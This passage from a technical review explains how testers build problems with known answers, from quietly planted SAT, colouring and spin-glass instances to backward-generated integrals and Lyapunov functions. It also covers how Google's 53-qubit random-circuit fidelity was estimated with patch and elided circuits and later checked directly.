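The solver tests agreed with this account. On five-colour puzzles with 100,000 points, a local-search program did equally well on planted and random graphs, as long as the random ones still had solutions. Neither this program, simulated annealing, nor solvers based on belief propagation could find the planted solution in polynomial time when c was between the point where random graphs lose their solutions and the last threshold. With three colours, the first and last thresholds are the same, and planted puzzles are easy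 at every c.

Most of these thresholds come from the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that mathematicians have only partly justified. By 2009 Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan had proved that planted and random colouring puzzles are equivalent, but only up to a lower c than the method predicts.

Some puzzles combine quiet planting and hardness more neatly. In a *locked* puzzle, changing one variable always breaks a constraint that was satisfied. One example requires exactly two of the four variables in every constraint to be true. Zdeborová and Krzakala calculate that one version of this puzzle becomes hard for known solvers once the average variable appears in more than 2.51 constraints, while planted and random puzzles stay equivalent up to 2.83. In that range, a tester can make hard puzzles that have known answers and closely match random ones. From 2.83 to 3.43, the planted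 puzzles are still hard, and almost all have just one solution and its mirror image.

Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, extended the method to SAT puzzles with K literals per clause. They gave each solution a weight that depends on how many literals it satisfies in each clause. With the right weights, the weighted total of solutions varies little between puzzles, even though the plain count varies a lot. Planting with these weights is therefore quiet at low densities. The balanced patterns of Jia and colleagues are one such choice of weights. The table gives the resulting thresholds, in clauses per variable.

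| Literals per clause | Random puzzles lose their solutions | Planting stops being quiet | Planted solution becomes easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 9.93 | 8.40 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 21.12 | 19.30 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 43.4 | 41.3 | 111.1 |

With four or more literals per clause, there is a range of clauses per variable in which random puzzles have no solutions and planted ones are hard to solve, but with three literals and these weights, there is no such range. Below 2.99 clauses per variable, the puzzles are so sparse that simulated annealing solves them quickly. Above 2.99, either simulated annealing or belief propagation, adapted to the weights, can find the planted solution. Jia and colleagues had seen WalkSAT take exponential time at 5.5 clauses per variable, and the balanced 3-SAT puzzles were as hard as random ones for the solvers they tried, but other solvers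 find them easier.

Barthel and colleagues had come close to identifying the problem earlier. They estimated that balanced 3-SAT puzzles are hard only if all three literals agree with the hidden solution in between 7.7% and 25% of clauses. Setting q to 0.618 gives 7.3%, just below that range. Krzakala and colleagues corrected the boundary of the range but confirmed the overall result, so hard planted 3-SAT puzzles do exist with other weights.

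### From indistinguishable to hard

At densities where random puzzles almost never have solutions, there is a simple argument that a well-hidden solution is hard to find. Suppose a fast program solves 10% of planted puzzles. If it finds a valid solution to a puzzle of unknown type, that puzzle is almost certainly planted, because random puzzles at that density almost never have one. The program could therefore be used to tell planted puzzles from random ones. So if no fast program can tell them apart, none can solve more than a negligible share of the planted ones. This argument doesn't require comparing scores on the two kinds of puzzle, which makes it attractive when nobody can grade answers to the target tasks.

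The converse does not hold, because a program might detect that a puzzle has a planted solution without being able to find it. Existing proofs of the premise cover only particular classes of program. A proof for all fast programs would settle the P versus NP question, because it would show that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast solution method.

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, gave a proof for a large class called *statistical algorithms*, which use the clauses only to estimate averages, such as how often a variable appears with a given demand. Simulated annealing and most standard convex optimisation methods have versions of this kind.

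The number of clauses such an algorithm needs depends on r, which Feldman and colleagues call the *distribution complexity*. Each literal scores +1 if it agrees with the hidden assignment and −1 if it disagrees, and r is the smallest number of positions in a clause whose scores have a product that does not average to zero. Under naive planting, a single literal's score averages 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7, so r = 1. The balanced 3-SAT puzzles have r = 2, because a single literal's score averages to zero but the product of two scores does not.

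In one of their examples, r = 3 and each clause has four literals. The probabilities that exactly one, two, three or four of them agree with the hidden solution are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Any given literal then agrees half the time, and any given pair agrees a quarter of the time, as with coin tosses. But any given three all agree with probability 5/32, compared with 4/32 for coin tosses, so a solver has to look at three literals together to find any information about the solution.

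In the version of the model where Feldman and colleagues' lower bound nearly matches their best algorithm, both are at about n^(r/2) clauses. When r = 2, that is a fixed number of clauses per variable, consistent with the finite thresholds in the table's last column. When r = 3, the number of clauses needed per variable grows with the size of the puzzle. With a million variables, statistical algorithms need about a billion clauses, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, although around 14 million are enough to leave only one possible answer. Between those figures, the clauses determine the answer but statistical algorithms cannot find it.

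### Quiet puzzles that are easy

By this measure, solutions are best hidden in XOR puzzles. In every clause of these puzzles, an odd number of literals agrees with the hidden solution. With three literals per clause, exactly one agrees in 75% of clauses and all three agree in the rest. Any two literals in a clause look like coin tosses, so r is 3, the highest possible value. WalkSAT needs exponential time on these puzzles.

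But someone who knows that an odd number of the three demands hold in every clause can turn each clause into an equation. The clause then determines whether an odd or an even number of its variables are true. The puzzle becomes a system of linear equations, which the school method of eliminating one variable at a time (*Gaussian elimination*) solves in about n³ steps. This method combines exact equations instead of estimating averages, so the lower bound does not apply to it.

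A few wrong equations are enough to make ordinary elimination fail. Feldman and colleagues suggest replacing a small share of the clauses with random ones, but then the hidden assignment no longer satisfies every clause. If 5% of the clauses in a three-literal puzzle are random, it violates an eighth of those, or about 0.6% of all clauses. Barthel and colleagues instead allow a few clauses in which two literals agree with the hidden assignment. If two agree in 2% of clauses, one in 74% and three in 24%, the hidden assignment still satisfies every clause, but 2% of the equations are wrong. Pairs of literals now give a little information about the hidden assignment, so r falls to 2.

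Feldman and colleagues conjecture that their limit holds for every fast algorithm once the clauses contain random noise. An earlier version of the conjecture relied on other means to rule out elimination, but Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett disproved it by combining elimination with guesses for some of the variables. So a proof that covers most known methods may not cover one that solves the puzzle.

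### Planting several solutions

Random puzzles often have many solutions, so a tester may want to plant several. Most earlier methods chose the pattern of a clause without considering which variables it contained, so they cannot plant two solutions that differ in K variables. They will sometimes produce a clause that the first solution satisfies only through variables on which the two differ, and that the second solution therefore violates.

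*Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) lets the pattern depend on the variables. For each clause, the generator picks a group of positions and chooses whether to negate an odd or even number of the variables there. For each planted solution, exactly one of these choices makes an odd number of the group's literals true, so at least one is true and the solution satisfies the clause. The generator makes the choice that works for more of the solutions, then repeats the step with another group for the rest. With seven solutions, the first group covers at least four, the second at least two of the three that may remain, and the third the last.

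The groups must not overlap in ways that reveal a pattern, so Ahmadi and colleagues take them from error-correcting codes that prevent this. Well-known codes of length seven show the trade-off for clauses with seven literals. A tester can plant one solution so that any six literals look like coin tosses, seven solutions so that any three do, or 15 so that any two do. The tester can also choose how the solutions differ, which matters because a solver might exploit nearly identical ones.

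Gaussian elimination solves these puzzles too, so Ahmadi and colleagues recommend adding a little noise. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has used these puzzles to test solvers inspired by quantum computing, and Ahmadi and colleagues report that the puzzles were among the hardest the programme generated.

### Planted problems for testing hardware

Companies also build special machines for optimisation, such as D-Wave's quantum annealers. Testers often give them *spin-glass* problems. A spin glass is a set of spins, each up or down, joined by couplings that favour either equal or opposite spins. The machine searches for the arrangement with the lowest energy. An arrangement's energy is easy to calculate, but it can be very hard to tell whether another arrangement has a lower one. Planting a solution therefore lets testers know the lowest energy in advance, which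 they could not learn by checking the machine's answer.

Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019), in *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*, divide a square grid into cells like the dark squares of a chessboard, so that each coupling belongs to one cell. In every cell, one weak coupling favours opposite spins and the other three favour equal ones. No arrangement can satisfy all four. Pointing every spin up violates only the weak one, so it gives the lowest energy in each cell and therefore in the whole grid. They then hide this solution by flipping some spins and adjusting their couplings to match. They can vary the hardness widely by changing how many of the other couplings are weak. Special algorithms for flat grids solve these problems exactly in polynomial time, so the problems are suitable stand-ins only when the solver being tested ignores the grid's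 structure.

Earlier ways of planting solutions in spin glasses often made the problems too easy. Problems built from loops of conflicting couplings were easier for many solvers than other standard tests, and problems assembled from small solved pieces were easier than random problems of similar size. Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols*, add that inspecting the assembled problems may reveal the pieces.

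They also point out that quiet planting is less useful at the sizes these machines can handle. Its guarantees apply to typical puzzles as the number of variables grows without limit, but the D-Wave machine current when Perera and colleagues wrote took at most 2,000 variables. At such sizes, planted and random puzzles may differ noticeably, and some puzzles may be easy even in a quiet collection.

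Mandrà and colleagues build problems from the McEliece encryption system. The sender encodes a message with a scrambled error-correcting code and flips some of the bits. Finding the message without the private key amounts to finding the single lowest-energy state of a spin system, so every problem should be as hard as breaking the encryption. But the couplings join many spins, and most machines accept only couplings between two or three. Translating the problem into that form adds many extra spins, so planting a solution can change both the kind of problem a solver faces and its difficulty.

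### Why hidden answers need one-way functions

Encryption and hard puzzles with known answers both depend on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Barthel and colleagues proposed using planted 3-SAT puzzles as such functions. A computer could store a puzzle whose hidden solution is the user's password, then check the password without keeping a copy of it.

Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist, explained in a 1995 essay why generating hard puzzles with known answers requires a one-way function. Suppose a fast program turns random bits into a puzzle and its answer, and nobody can quickly solve most of the puzzles. Then the function that takes the random bits to the puzzle alone is one-way, because anyone who could quickly reverse it could find bits that produce the same puzzle, run the program on them and get an answer. Conversely, given a one-way function,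 a tester can create such a puzzle by choosing an input, computing the output, and asking the solver for any input that gives the same output.

No one can quickly make hard puzzles together with their answers unless one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved that they do. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what mathematicians know. In one, which he called Pessiland, many random puzzles are hard but there are no one-way functions. Everyday encryption is secure only if we don't live in Pessiland. A tester there could easily produce hard puzzles, but any fast method that also supplied the answers would produce puzzles that a fast program could solve. To get answers to the hard ones, the tester would have to solve them slowly, which is possible only for small puzzles.

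## Integrals built backwards from their answers

A tester can write an integration problem with a known answer by choosing the answer first and differentiating it. Differentiation follows fixed rules and takes a computer almost no time, even for very long formulas. Integration, which means finding a function with a given derivative, is much harder. Most functions, such as exp(x²), have no integral that can be written by combining powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Anyone can usually check a proposed integral by differentiating it, but when a solver fails on a random function, the reason may be that no such formula exists.

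In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to turn functions into their integrals, much as a translation program turns French into English. They needed millions of solved integrals for training, which they generated in three ways. All three methods gave correct answers but produced very different problems.

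### Three ways to make a problem

In the forward method, a program generates a random function and uses SymPy, a free mathematics package, to integrate it. Lample and Charton kept only the functions that SymPy could integrate. One of them is the short function x(2x + cos 2x), which has a longer integral, 2x³/3 + x sin(2x)/2 + cos(2x)/4.

In the backward method, the program writes a random answer and differentiates it. If the answer is x tan(eˣ/x), the problem becomes

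tan(eˣ/x) + (x − 1)eˣ / (x cos²(eˣ/x))

Here the problem is much longer than the answer. The problem also contains eˣ/x twice, which hints at what the answer is made of.

The backward method almost never produces a simple problem like x³ sin x. Its integral is −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x, and a random formula generator is very unlikely to write exactly those four terms. Lample and Charton therefore added a third method, based on integration by parts. For two functions F and G with derivatives f and g, the integral of Fg equals FG minus the integral of fG. With F = x³ and G = −cos x, this gives

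∫ x³ sin x dx = −x³ cos x + ∫ 3x² cos x dx

If the collection already contains the last integral, the program gets a new solved problem without asking SymPy.

The table gives the average lengths, in symbols.

| Method | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 17.5 | 26.4 |

### Testing each model on the other kinds

Lample and Charton trained four models on different mixtures and tested each on new problems of all three kinds. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's 50 guesses was right. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

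| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Each model solved nearly all problems of the kinds it had trained on. The backward-trained model solved only about a quarter of the forward problems, and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. With one guess per problem instead of 50, the two lowest scores in the table drop to 10.9% and 18.9%.

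Lample and Charton attribute the low scores to the relative lengths of problems and answers. A model that has only seen backward problems learns that integrating makes formulas shorter, which is wrong for forward problems. This would also explain why the forward-trained model did well on by-parts problems, which are short and tend to have longer answers, like the problems it was trained on. They conclude that the low scores came from how they made the data, and that mixing the methods largely fixes the problem. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but a tester with only backward problems would still have reported 99.7% for a model that solves 27.5% of forward ones.

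Neither kind of problem is harder for every solver. SymPy solves all the forward problems, because Lample and Charton selected them that way, but only 30% of the backward ones. The backward-trained model does better on the backward problems. Knowing a problem's answer makes solutions easy to check but doesn't show whether the problem is typical. For some random puzzles, quiet planting can show this by comparing planted puzzles with a well-defined random collection. Integrals have no such collection, and even the forward problems include only those SymPy can solve.

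### Davis's critique of the test set

Lample and Charton also reported that their model outperformed commercial mathematics software on 500 backward problems. The model solved 98.4% with a single guess. Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. Lample and Charton left forward problems out of this comparison because software had already solved them all.

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive but the claim overstated. A backward test set consists almost entirely of long problems with short answers, because differentiating nested functions makes them grow quickly. For example, an answer of four nested sines has four function signs. Its derivative, which becomes the problem, is a product of four factors with four, three, two and one signs, or ten in all. With k nested functions, the problem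 has k(k + 1)/2. Davis thought it understandable that the makers of Mathematica had given such unusual problems little priority. He also suspected that the model might rely on the order in which the software writes the factors of a derivative, which nobody seemed to have tested.

Other kinds of problems were missing altogether. The function sin²(exp(eˣ)) + cos²(exp(eˣ)) looks complicated, but it always equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward and by-parts methods cannot produce this kind of problem, and the forward method would do so only by a very unlikely coincidence. The test also contained no functions without an integral. Given one of those, the model would still return an answer, necessarily a wrong one, whereas Mathematica would presumably give up. Davis argued that if a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would easily beat the model on random functions.

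He proposed a narrower claim, that the model beats Mathematica and Matlab on enormously complicated functions of one variable whose integrals are much shorter and contain only small whole-number constants. The expression lengths and cross-generator scores in Lample and Charton's own paper support his claim.

Charton told Davis privately that the system did not simplify problems before solving them, and so could not have solved the disguised ones. Davis considered this easy to fix. *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) answers the broader complaint that such models fail outside their training data, but not Davis's points about the test set. Charton trained models to find the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. A model trained on the standard kind of random matrix scored 100% on that kind and between 0% and 39% on six others. Another,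 trained on matrices with a wider spread of eigenvalues, scored 100% on all seven. A well-chosen generator can thus prepare a model for problems made in other ways. Charton could test on any kind of matrix because ordinary software can compute the eigenvalues of any small matrix, but a tester who relies on planted answers usually can't choose test problems this freely.

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested Lample and Charton's released model, which had trained on all three kinds of problem. With ten guesses per problem, the model scored between 95.6% and 99.6% on the original test sets. It could integrate 30 cos(39x) but not 17 cos(83x), and it failed on about 21% of problems of this form with coefficients up to 100. It also failed on 14.5% of sums of two test problems that it had solved separately. This was a small model built for one task,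 so its failures don't show what current systems can integrate.

Even the near-perfect scores may be partly due to repetition. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) cites an analysis that found up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training expression only by a constant or a sign. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) introduces a newer generator that, according to Shafiq and colleagues, supplies the missing problems whose answers are about as long as the problems themselves. Researchers still have no agreed test set for integration, although two large independent collections exist. One has more than 72,000 problems, and the makers of Maple use the other to test their software.

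### Can a generator avoid the bias?

For some problems, no fast generator can produce every question with its correct answer. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved this for hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. They assume that NP differs from coNP, which means roughly that some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof of unsolvability. If a fast generator labels a puzzle "unsolvable", the record of its random choices amounts to a short proof of that label. It therefore can't produce puzzles that lack such a proof, and those it does produce form a theoretically easier problem.

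That problem may still be hard in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out a generator that can produce every solvable 3-SAT puzzle by planting solutions, because a solution is a short proof that the puzzle is solvable. But such a generator may still produce some kinds of puzzle much more or less often than they occur among the targets.

Yehuda and colleagues also tested whether a model could decide if every result of one database query must also be a result of another. They labelled a small set of examples with a theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each by rewriting it in ways that kept the label correct. The model scored 94.2% on new examples made the same way, but did worse on two sets that the prover had labelled directly. On one of those sets, always answering "no" would have scored above 90%.

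### Systems built around a Lyapunov function

Charton used backward generation again for the problem of finding *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function shows that a system, such as a swinging pendulum with friction, is stable around a resting point, meaning that the system stays near that point if it starts close enough. The function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that such a function guarantees stability, but mathematicians have no general method for finding one, only methods for special cases.

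Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, chose a function V first and then built a system around it. The simplest such system always moves straight downhill on V, but its equations of motion are the derivatives of V with their signs reversed, so a solver could recover V by ordinary integration. To prevent this, they rescaled the downhill motion separately in each direction and added sideways motion along the contours of V, which leaves its value unchanged.

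Take V = x² + 2y². Moving straight downhill gives the velocities −2x and −4y. Multiply the second by x², then add the sideways velocities 4xy and −2x². The system is now

x′ = −2x + 4xy
y′ = −4x²y − 2x²

V changes at the rate 2x·x′ + 4y·y′ = −4x² − 16x²y², which is never positive, so V is still a Lyapunov function for the system but harder to spot. Some sideways motions would have left the steepness of V visible in the equations as a common factor, so Alfarano and colleagues avoided those too.

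Existing algorithms can sometimes find Lyapunov functions for small polynomial systems, so Alfarano and colleagues could also make forward problems by generating random systems and keeping the ones an algorithm could solve. A second forward set asked for *barrier functions*, which meet a weaker condition because they can be zero away from the resting point. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 50 guesses.

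| Training systems | Backward test | Forward test, Lyapunov | Forward test, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million backward | 100 | 73 | 35 |
| The same plus 300 forward | 99 | 83 | 89 |

The 300 extra examples were all barrier problems, yet they also improved the Lyapunov score. On a separate set of 1,500 systems that a standard algorithm can solve, adding them raised the score from 54% to 84%. Alfarano and colleagues argue that a model that had only learned to undo the construction would have scored near zero on forward systems. Their results support that, and the drop was much smaller than in the 2019 integration study. But someone with only the backward test would have expected nearly 100% on systems where the model got 73%, 54% or 35%.

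The forward tests have their own bias, since they contain only systems of two or three equations that an algorithm could already solve. The aim was to find Lyapunov functions that nobody knew. On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, the improved model found one for 10.1%, compared with 2.1% for the best existing tool. For non-polynomial systems, which no known algorithm can handle, a related model found one for 12.7%. Alfarano and colleagues had removed the systems that were easy to recognise as unstable, but nobody knows how many of the rest were stable, so the model may have solved nearly all the solvable ones or only a small share.

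### Newer generators

Researchers have continued to build problems from their answers, including problems about *Gröbner bases*, which are simplified sets of polynomial equations with the same solutions as the original set. *HATSolver* (2025) uses a method that starts with a simple basis and multiplies it by random matrices to produce a complicated system. Knowing the answer in advance is valuable because, as Shafiq and colleagues explain, it is hard to check that a proposed Gröbner basis is the basis of the original system, even though it is easy to check that it is a Gröbner basis.

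*Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation* (Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon, 2025) proves that this method produces sufficiently general systems. The proof is a stronger argument than a high score on the generator's own problems. But the method starts only from bases in which one variable determines all the others, and even a wide range of systems may still differ in difficulty from those in real applications. Shafiq and colleagues note that most studies of Gröbner bases still train and test on the same random generators.

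When a language model writes the problem, even the marking can be wrong. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that starts with working code for a planning problem and has a model write a word problem to match. The text may not describe the problem that the code solves, so the method needs an extra check.

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps a known number in a mathematics problem with the problem's answer. "How many pens are in 12 boxes of 5?" might become "60 pens fill boxes of 5. How many boxes are there?" A new problem is kept only if a language model finds the hidden number. This removes faulty problems, but probably also some sound ones that the model can't solve.

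Reversing the problems made them harder for some models and easier for others. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score fell from 41.8% to 28.9%, while the score of a Qwen2.5 model of the same size rose from 4.6% to 36.8%. The AIME set is small, so chance may account for some of these changes. On a larger set of 500 problems, several models had similar averages before and after the reversal but solved different problems.

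## Quantum circuits too large to simulate

A tester can start with the target task and change it just enough to make the result checkable, instead of building a problem around an answer. Google did this in 2019 with Sycamore, a quantum processor that ran a calculation too large for any computer of the time to check. Google used slightly reduced versions of the same calculation to estimate how well the processor had done. Three years later, other researchers checked the original directly.

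### The calculation and its score

A *qubit*, or quantum bit, gives 0 or 1 when measured. Before measurement, describing the joint state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. A *gate* is a brief operation on one or two qubits that changes these amplitudes, and a *circuit* is a sequence of gates. In each *cycle* of Google's circuits, the processor applied a randomly chosen one-qubit gate to each qubit, then two-qubit gates to pairs of neighbours. After the last cycle, it measured all the qubits, which gave a string of zeros and ones. The circuit determines how likely each string is, and the processor's task is to produce strings with those probabilities.

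*Fidelity* measures how close the processor's final state is to the state perfect gates would produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Google's noise model, it is roughly the share of runs without errors, and the other runs produce every string equally often. The target was the fidelity of a random circuit with 53 qubits and 20 cycles.

Google used a score called *cross-entropy benchmarking*, which *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) had introduced along with a plan to extrapolate it to circuits that nobody could simulate. The tester runs the circuit many times and calculates, for each string that comes out, the probability P that an error-free processor would have produced it. Then

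fidelity ≈ 2ⁿ × (average P) − 1

Strings picked at random have an average P of 1/2ⁿ, which gives a score of 0. An error-free processor produces the likelier strings more often, which raises the average to about 2/2ⁿ and the score to 1. At a fidelity of 0.2%, the average is only 0.2% higher than for random strings, so the tester needs millions of strings to detect the difference. With three million strings, the standard error is 0.058 percentage points.

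Calculating P is the hard part, because 53 qubits have about nine quadrillion amplitudes. *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung, 2021) estimates that Google's simulation program would have needed a million years on Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2019, to check three million strings from the 20-cycle circuit.

### Removing a few gates

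The amount of computation needed to simulate a circuit depends heavily on how strongly its parts are linked. Two separate circuits of about 27 qubits have only some 134 million amplitudes each, which an ordinary server can easily handle. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (Google AI Quantum and collaborators, 2019) describes two kinds of stand-in circuit that exploit this.

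*Patch circuits* leave out every two-qubit gate between two halves of the processor. The halves run simultaneously as separate circuits, and the tester multiplies their fidelities. *Elided circuits* leave out only the earliest of those gates. The halves still become entangled, so neither can be fully described separately. Simulating an elided circuit therefore takes much more computation than simulating a patch circuit, but less than simulating the full circuit. The table gives the gate counts at 53 qubits and 20 cycles.

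| Circuit | One-qubit gates | Two-qubit gates | Of these, between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,113 | 430 | 35 |
| Elided | 1,113 | 408 | 13 |
| Patch | 1,113 | 395 | 0 |

The stand-in circuits are almost as demanding for the hardware as the target circuit. A patch circuit has 8% fewer two-qubit gates than the target and an elided circuit has 5% fewer, but the processor still has to measure all 53 qubits. The two halves run at the same time, so they can still interfere with each other. Removing the gates doesn't make the task much easier, because qubits also lose information while idle.

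### Why the scores should carry over

Google could simulate all three kinds of circuit at up to 38 qubits and 14 cycles. The patch fidelities typically differed from the full ones by about 5% of their value, and by 10% at worst. The elided fidelities averaged 1.01 times the full ones, with a standard deviation of 5%. A Chinese group found somewhat larger differences on its processor, Zuchongzhi. For circuits of 15 to 56 qubits and 10 cycles, *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) gives average ratios of 1.05 for patch circuits and 1.10 for elided ones.

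Google also predicted the fidelities from the error rates of single components:

fidelity ≈ (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) …

Each gate and each measured qubit contributes one factor, where e is that component's chance of failing. Suppose one-qubit gates fail 0.15% of the time, two-qubit gates 0.5% and measurements 4%. For the full circuit, the three groups contribute factors of 0.188, 0.116 and 0.115, which multiply to about 0.25%. Using the error rates it had measured, Google predicted fidelities for patch circuits that were within 10 to 20% of the observed values, even for circuits with around a thousand gates.

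This formula gives a reason for the match. If a run fails whenever any component fails, and components fail independently, circuits with nearly the same components should have nearly the same fidelity, however entangled their halves are. The main risk was that large amounts of entanglement might cause new kinds of errors. Patch circuits could not rule this out, because their halves never become entangled. Elided circuits were a better test, though at 50 qubits and 14 cycles, an elided circuit could have at most about half the entanglement between its halves that the full circuit had. At 53 qubits and 20 cycles, the two should have been close.

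Google ran ten elided circuits of that size, collected three million strings from each, and estimated the target's fidelity at 0.224%, plus or minus 0.021 percentage points.

### Checking the target after all

Researchers soon found much faster ways to simulate the full circuits. They write a circuit as a network of small tables of numbers and search for an order of multiplying the tables that takes little computation. According to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026), one early method of this kind was estimated to be about 10,000 times faster than Google had assumed. Kalachev and colleagues saved more time by storing intermediate results that many strings share. They used eight graphics processors to calculate the fidelities of Google's full 53-qubit circuits at 12, 14 and 16 cycles.

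Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) then did the same at 20 cycles in *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction*. They used 107,520 processors of a Chinese Sunway supercomputer for eight and a half days, which cost about 1.5 million yuan.

| Cycles | Google's estimate (%) | Fidelity from exact probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.47 |
| 14 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
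| 16 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.224 ± 0.021 | 0.191 ± 0.058 |

The last row is the target, but it is the least precise comparison. Liu and colleagues calculated the probabilities exactly, but for only three million strings, as many as Google had collected from one circuit, so the true fidelity could be between about 0.08% and 0.31%. This rules out an estimate several times too high, but not one off by a third. The other rows are averages over ten circuits, with a sampling error of only 3 to 5% of the fidelity. They are better evidence for the method, since in 2019 nobody had checked a full circuit of this type beyond 10 cycles.

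### What critics dispute

Kalai, Rinott and Shoham (2023), in *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim*, found the component formula suspiciously accurate. Quantum computers are sensitive to interactions with their surroundings, so it would be surprising if hundreds of components failed independently. Kalai had predicted that devices of this kind could not outperform ordinary computers, and the three acknowledge that this may have biased his assessment. An earlier paper, *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2022), calls the formula's success the strongest challenge to the experiment's reliability, but adds that outside calculations confirmed the formula's predictions for many circuits that Google could not simulate. Kalachev and colleagues had also checked 14-cycle circuits of various sizes at Kalai's suggestion, and the results agreed well with the formula.

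Kalai and colleagues also have some smaller complaints. Google expected patch circuits to have about 10% higher fidelity than full ones because they have fewer gates, but their advantage was slightly smaller than that. Google says this is because it had tuned the gates for full circuits, which Kalai and colleagues find unconvincing. They also object that Google took the random gates for more than 900 circuits from just ten large ones, and chose them before it calibrated the processor. In future experiments, they want the calibration to come first and every circuit to get new random gates, so that nobody can tune the processor to the test, even by accident.

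A high cross-entropy score also doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Kalai and colleagues describe work by Xun Gao and others, who used an ordinary computer to cut the target circuit into separate pieces and sample from them. This took 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor and produced strings with 8% of Google's score. So the same cutting that makes a circuit easy to check also makes its score easier to imitate. This doesn't cast much doubt on Sycamore, whose strings came from running the actual circuit, but a tester could not rely on the score alone if whoever supplies the strings might be trying to inflate it.

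### Running a circuit forwards and then backwards

Patch and elided circuits still require simulations. *Measuring the Capabilities of Quantum Computers* (Proctor, Rudinger and colleagues, 2020) avoids simulation by using *mirror circuits*, in which the processor runs a circuit and then the gates that undo it. If nothing goes wrong, measuring the qubits gives a bit string that the tester knows in advance, whatever the circuit's size. The score is the share of runs that give this string, with a small correction for runs that give it by chance.

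A plain reversal might be too easy, because a systematic error in the first half could cancel the same error in the second. Proctor and colleagues therefore insert extra operations before, between and after the halves. Some of these operations change the final string in a way the tester can calculate.

They used mirror circuits to compare random circuits with structured ones on eight processors from IBM and Rigetti. The structured circuits repeated a short block of gates and had about the same number of qubits, layers and two-qubit gates as the random ones. On every processor, the worst structured circuits did worse than the worst random ones. Rigetti's Aspen 4 ran all the one-qubit random circuits successfully up to a depth of 128 layers but failed on structured ones with 32. In the most extreme cases, structured circuits failed at about a tenth of the size.

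Part of the reason is that some errors are systematic. Suppose a gate always rotates a qubit one degree too far. If a circuit applies the gate 100 times and the errors all point the same way, they add up to 100 degrees, which gives a 59% chance of reading the wrong value. If other gates randomly change the direction of the errors, the total is typically about 10 degrees, and the chance of a wrong reading is under 1%. Random circuits scramble errors this way, while structured circuits can let them build up.

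Proctor and colleagues also found that success rates fell faster with the number of qubits than the manufacturers' published error rates implied. They attribute this to crosstalk, in which operating one qubit disturbs others. The published rates correctly predicted the average performance of most random circuits with one or two qubits, but were generally too optimistic. Google's formula probably did better because Google applied it only to random circuits and used error rates measured while all the gates were running together, which include much of the crosstalk. Its stand-ins were suitable because they and the target were all random circuits. Useful quantum algorithms usually have repeated structure, so a processor may run them less well than its score on random circuits of the same size suggests.

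### Circuits that remain out of reach

Newer processors run circuits that the faster simulations still can't handle. One is Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, which uses trapped charged atoms instead of superconducting circuits. *Helios* (2025) therefore uses mirror circuits to estimate the machine's fidelity on random circuits.

In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined mirror circuits with patch circuits to test 61 qubits of an IBM processor. Their main target circuit had 36 cycles. The Frontier supercomputer would need about two days to calculate the probability of a single output string from it, and some 5,000 years for a million strings calculated separately. The mirror and patch estimates of fidelity agreed at every depth the team compared, from 20 to 40 cycles, and were about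 0.2% for the main target.

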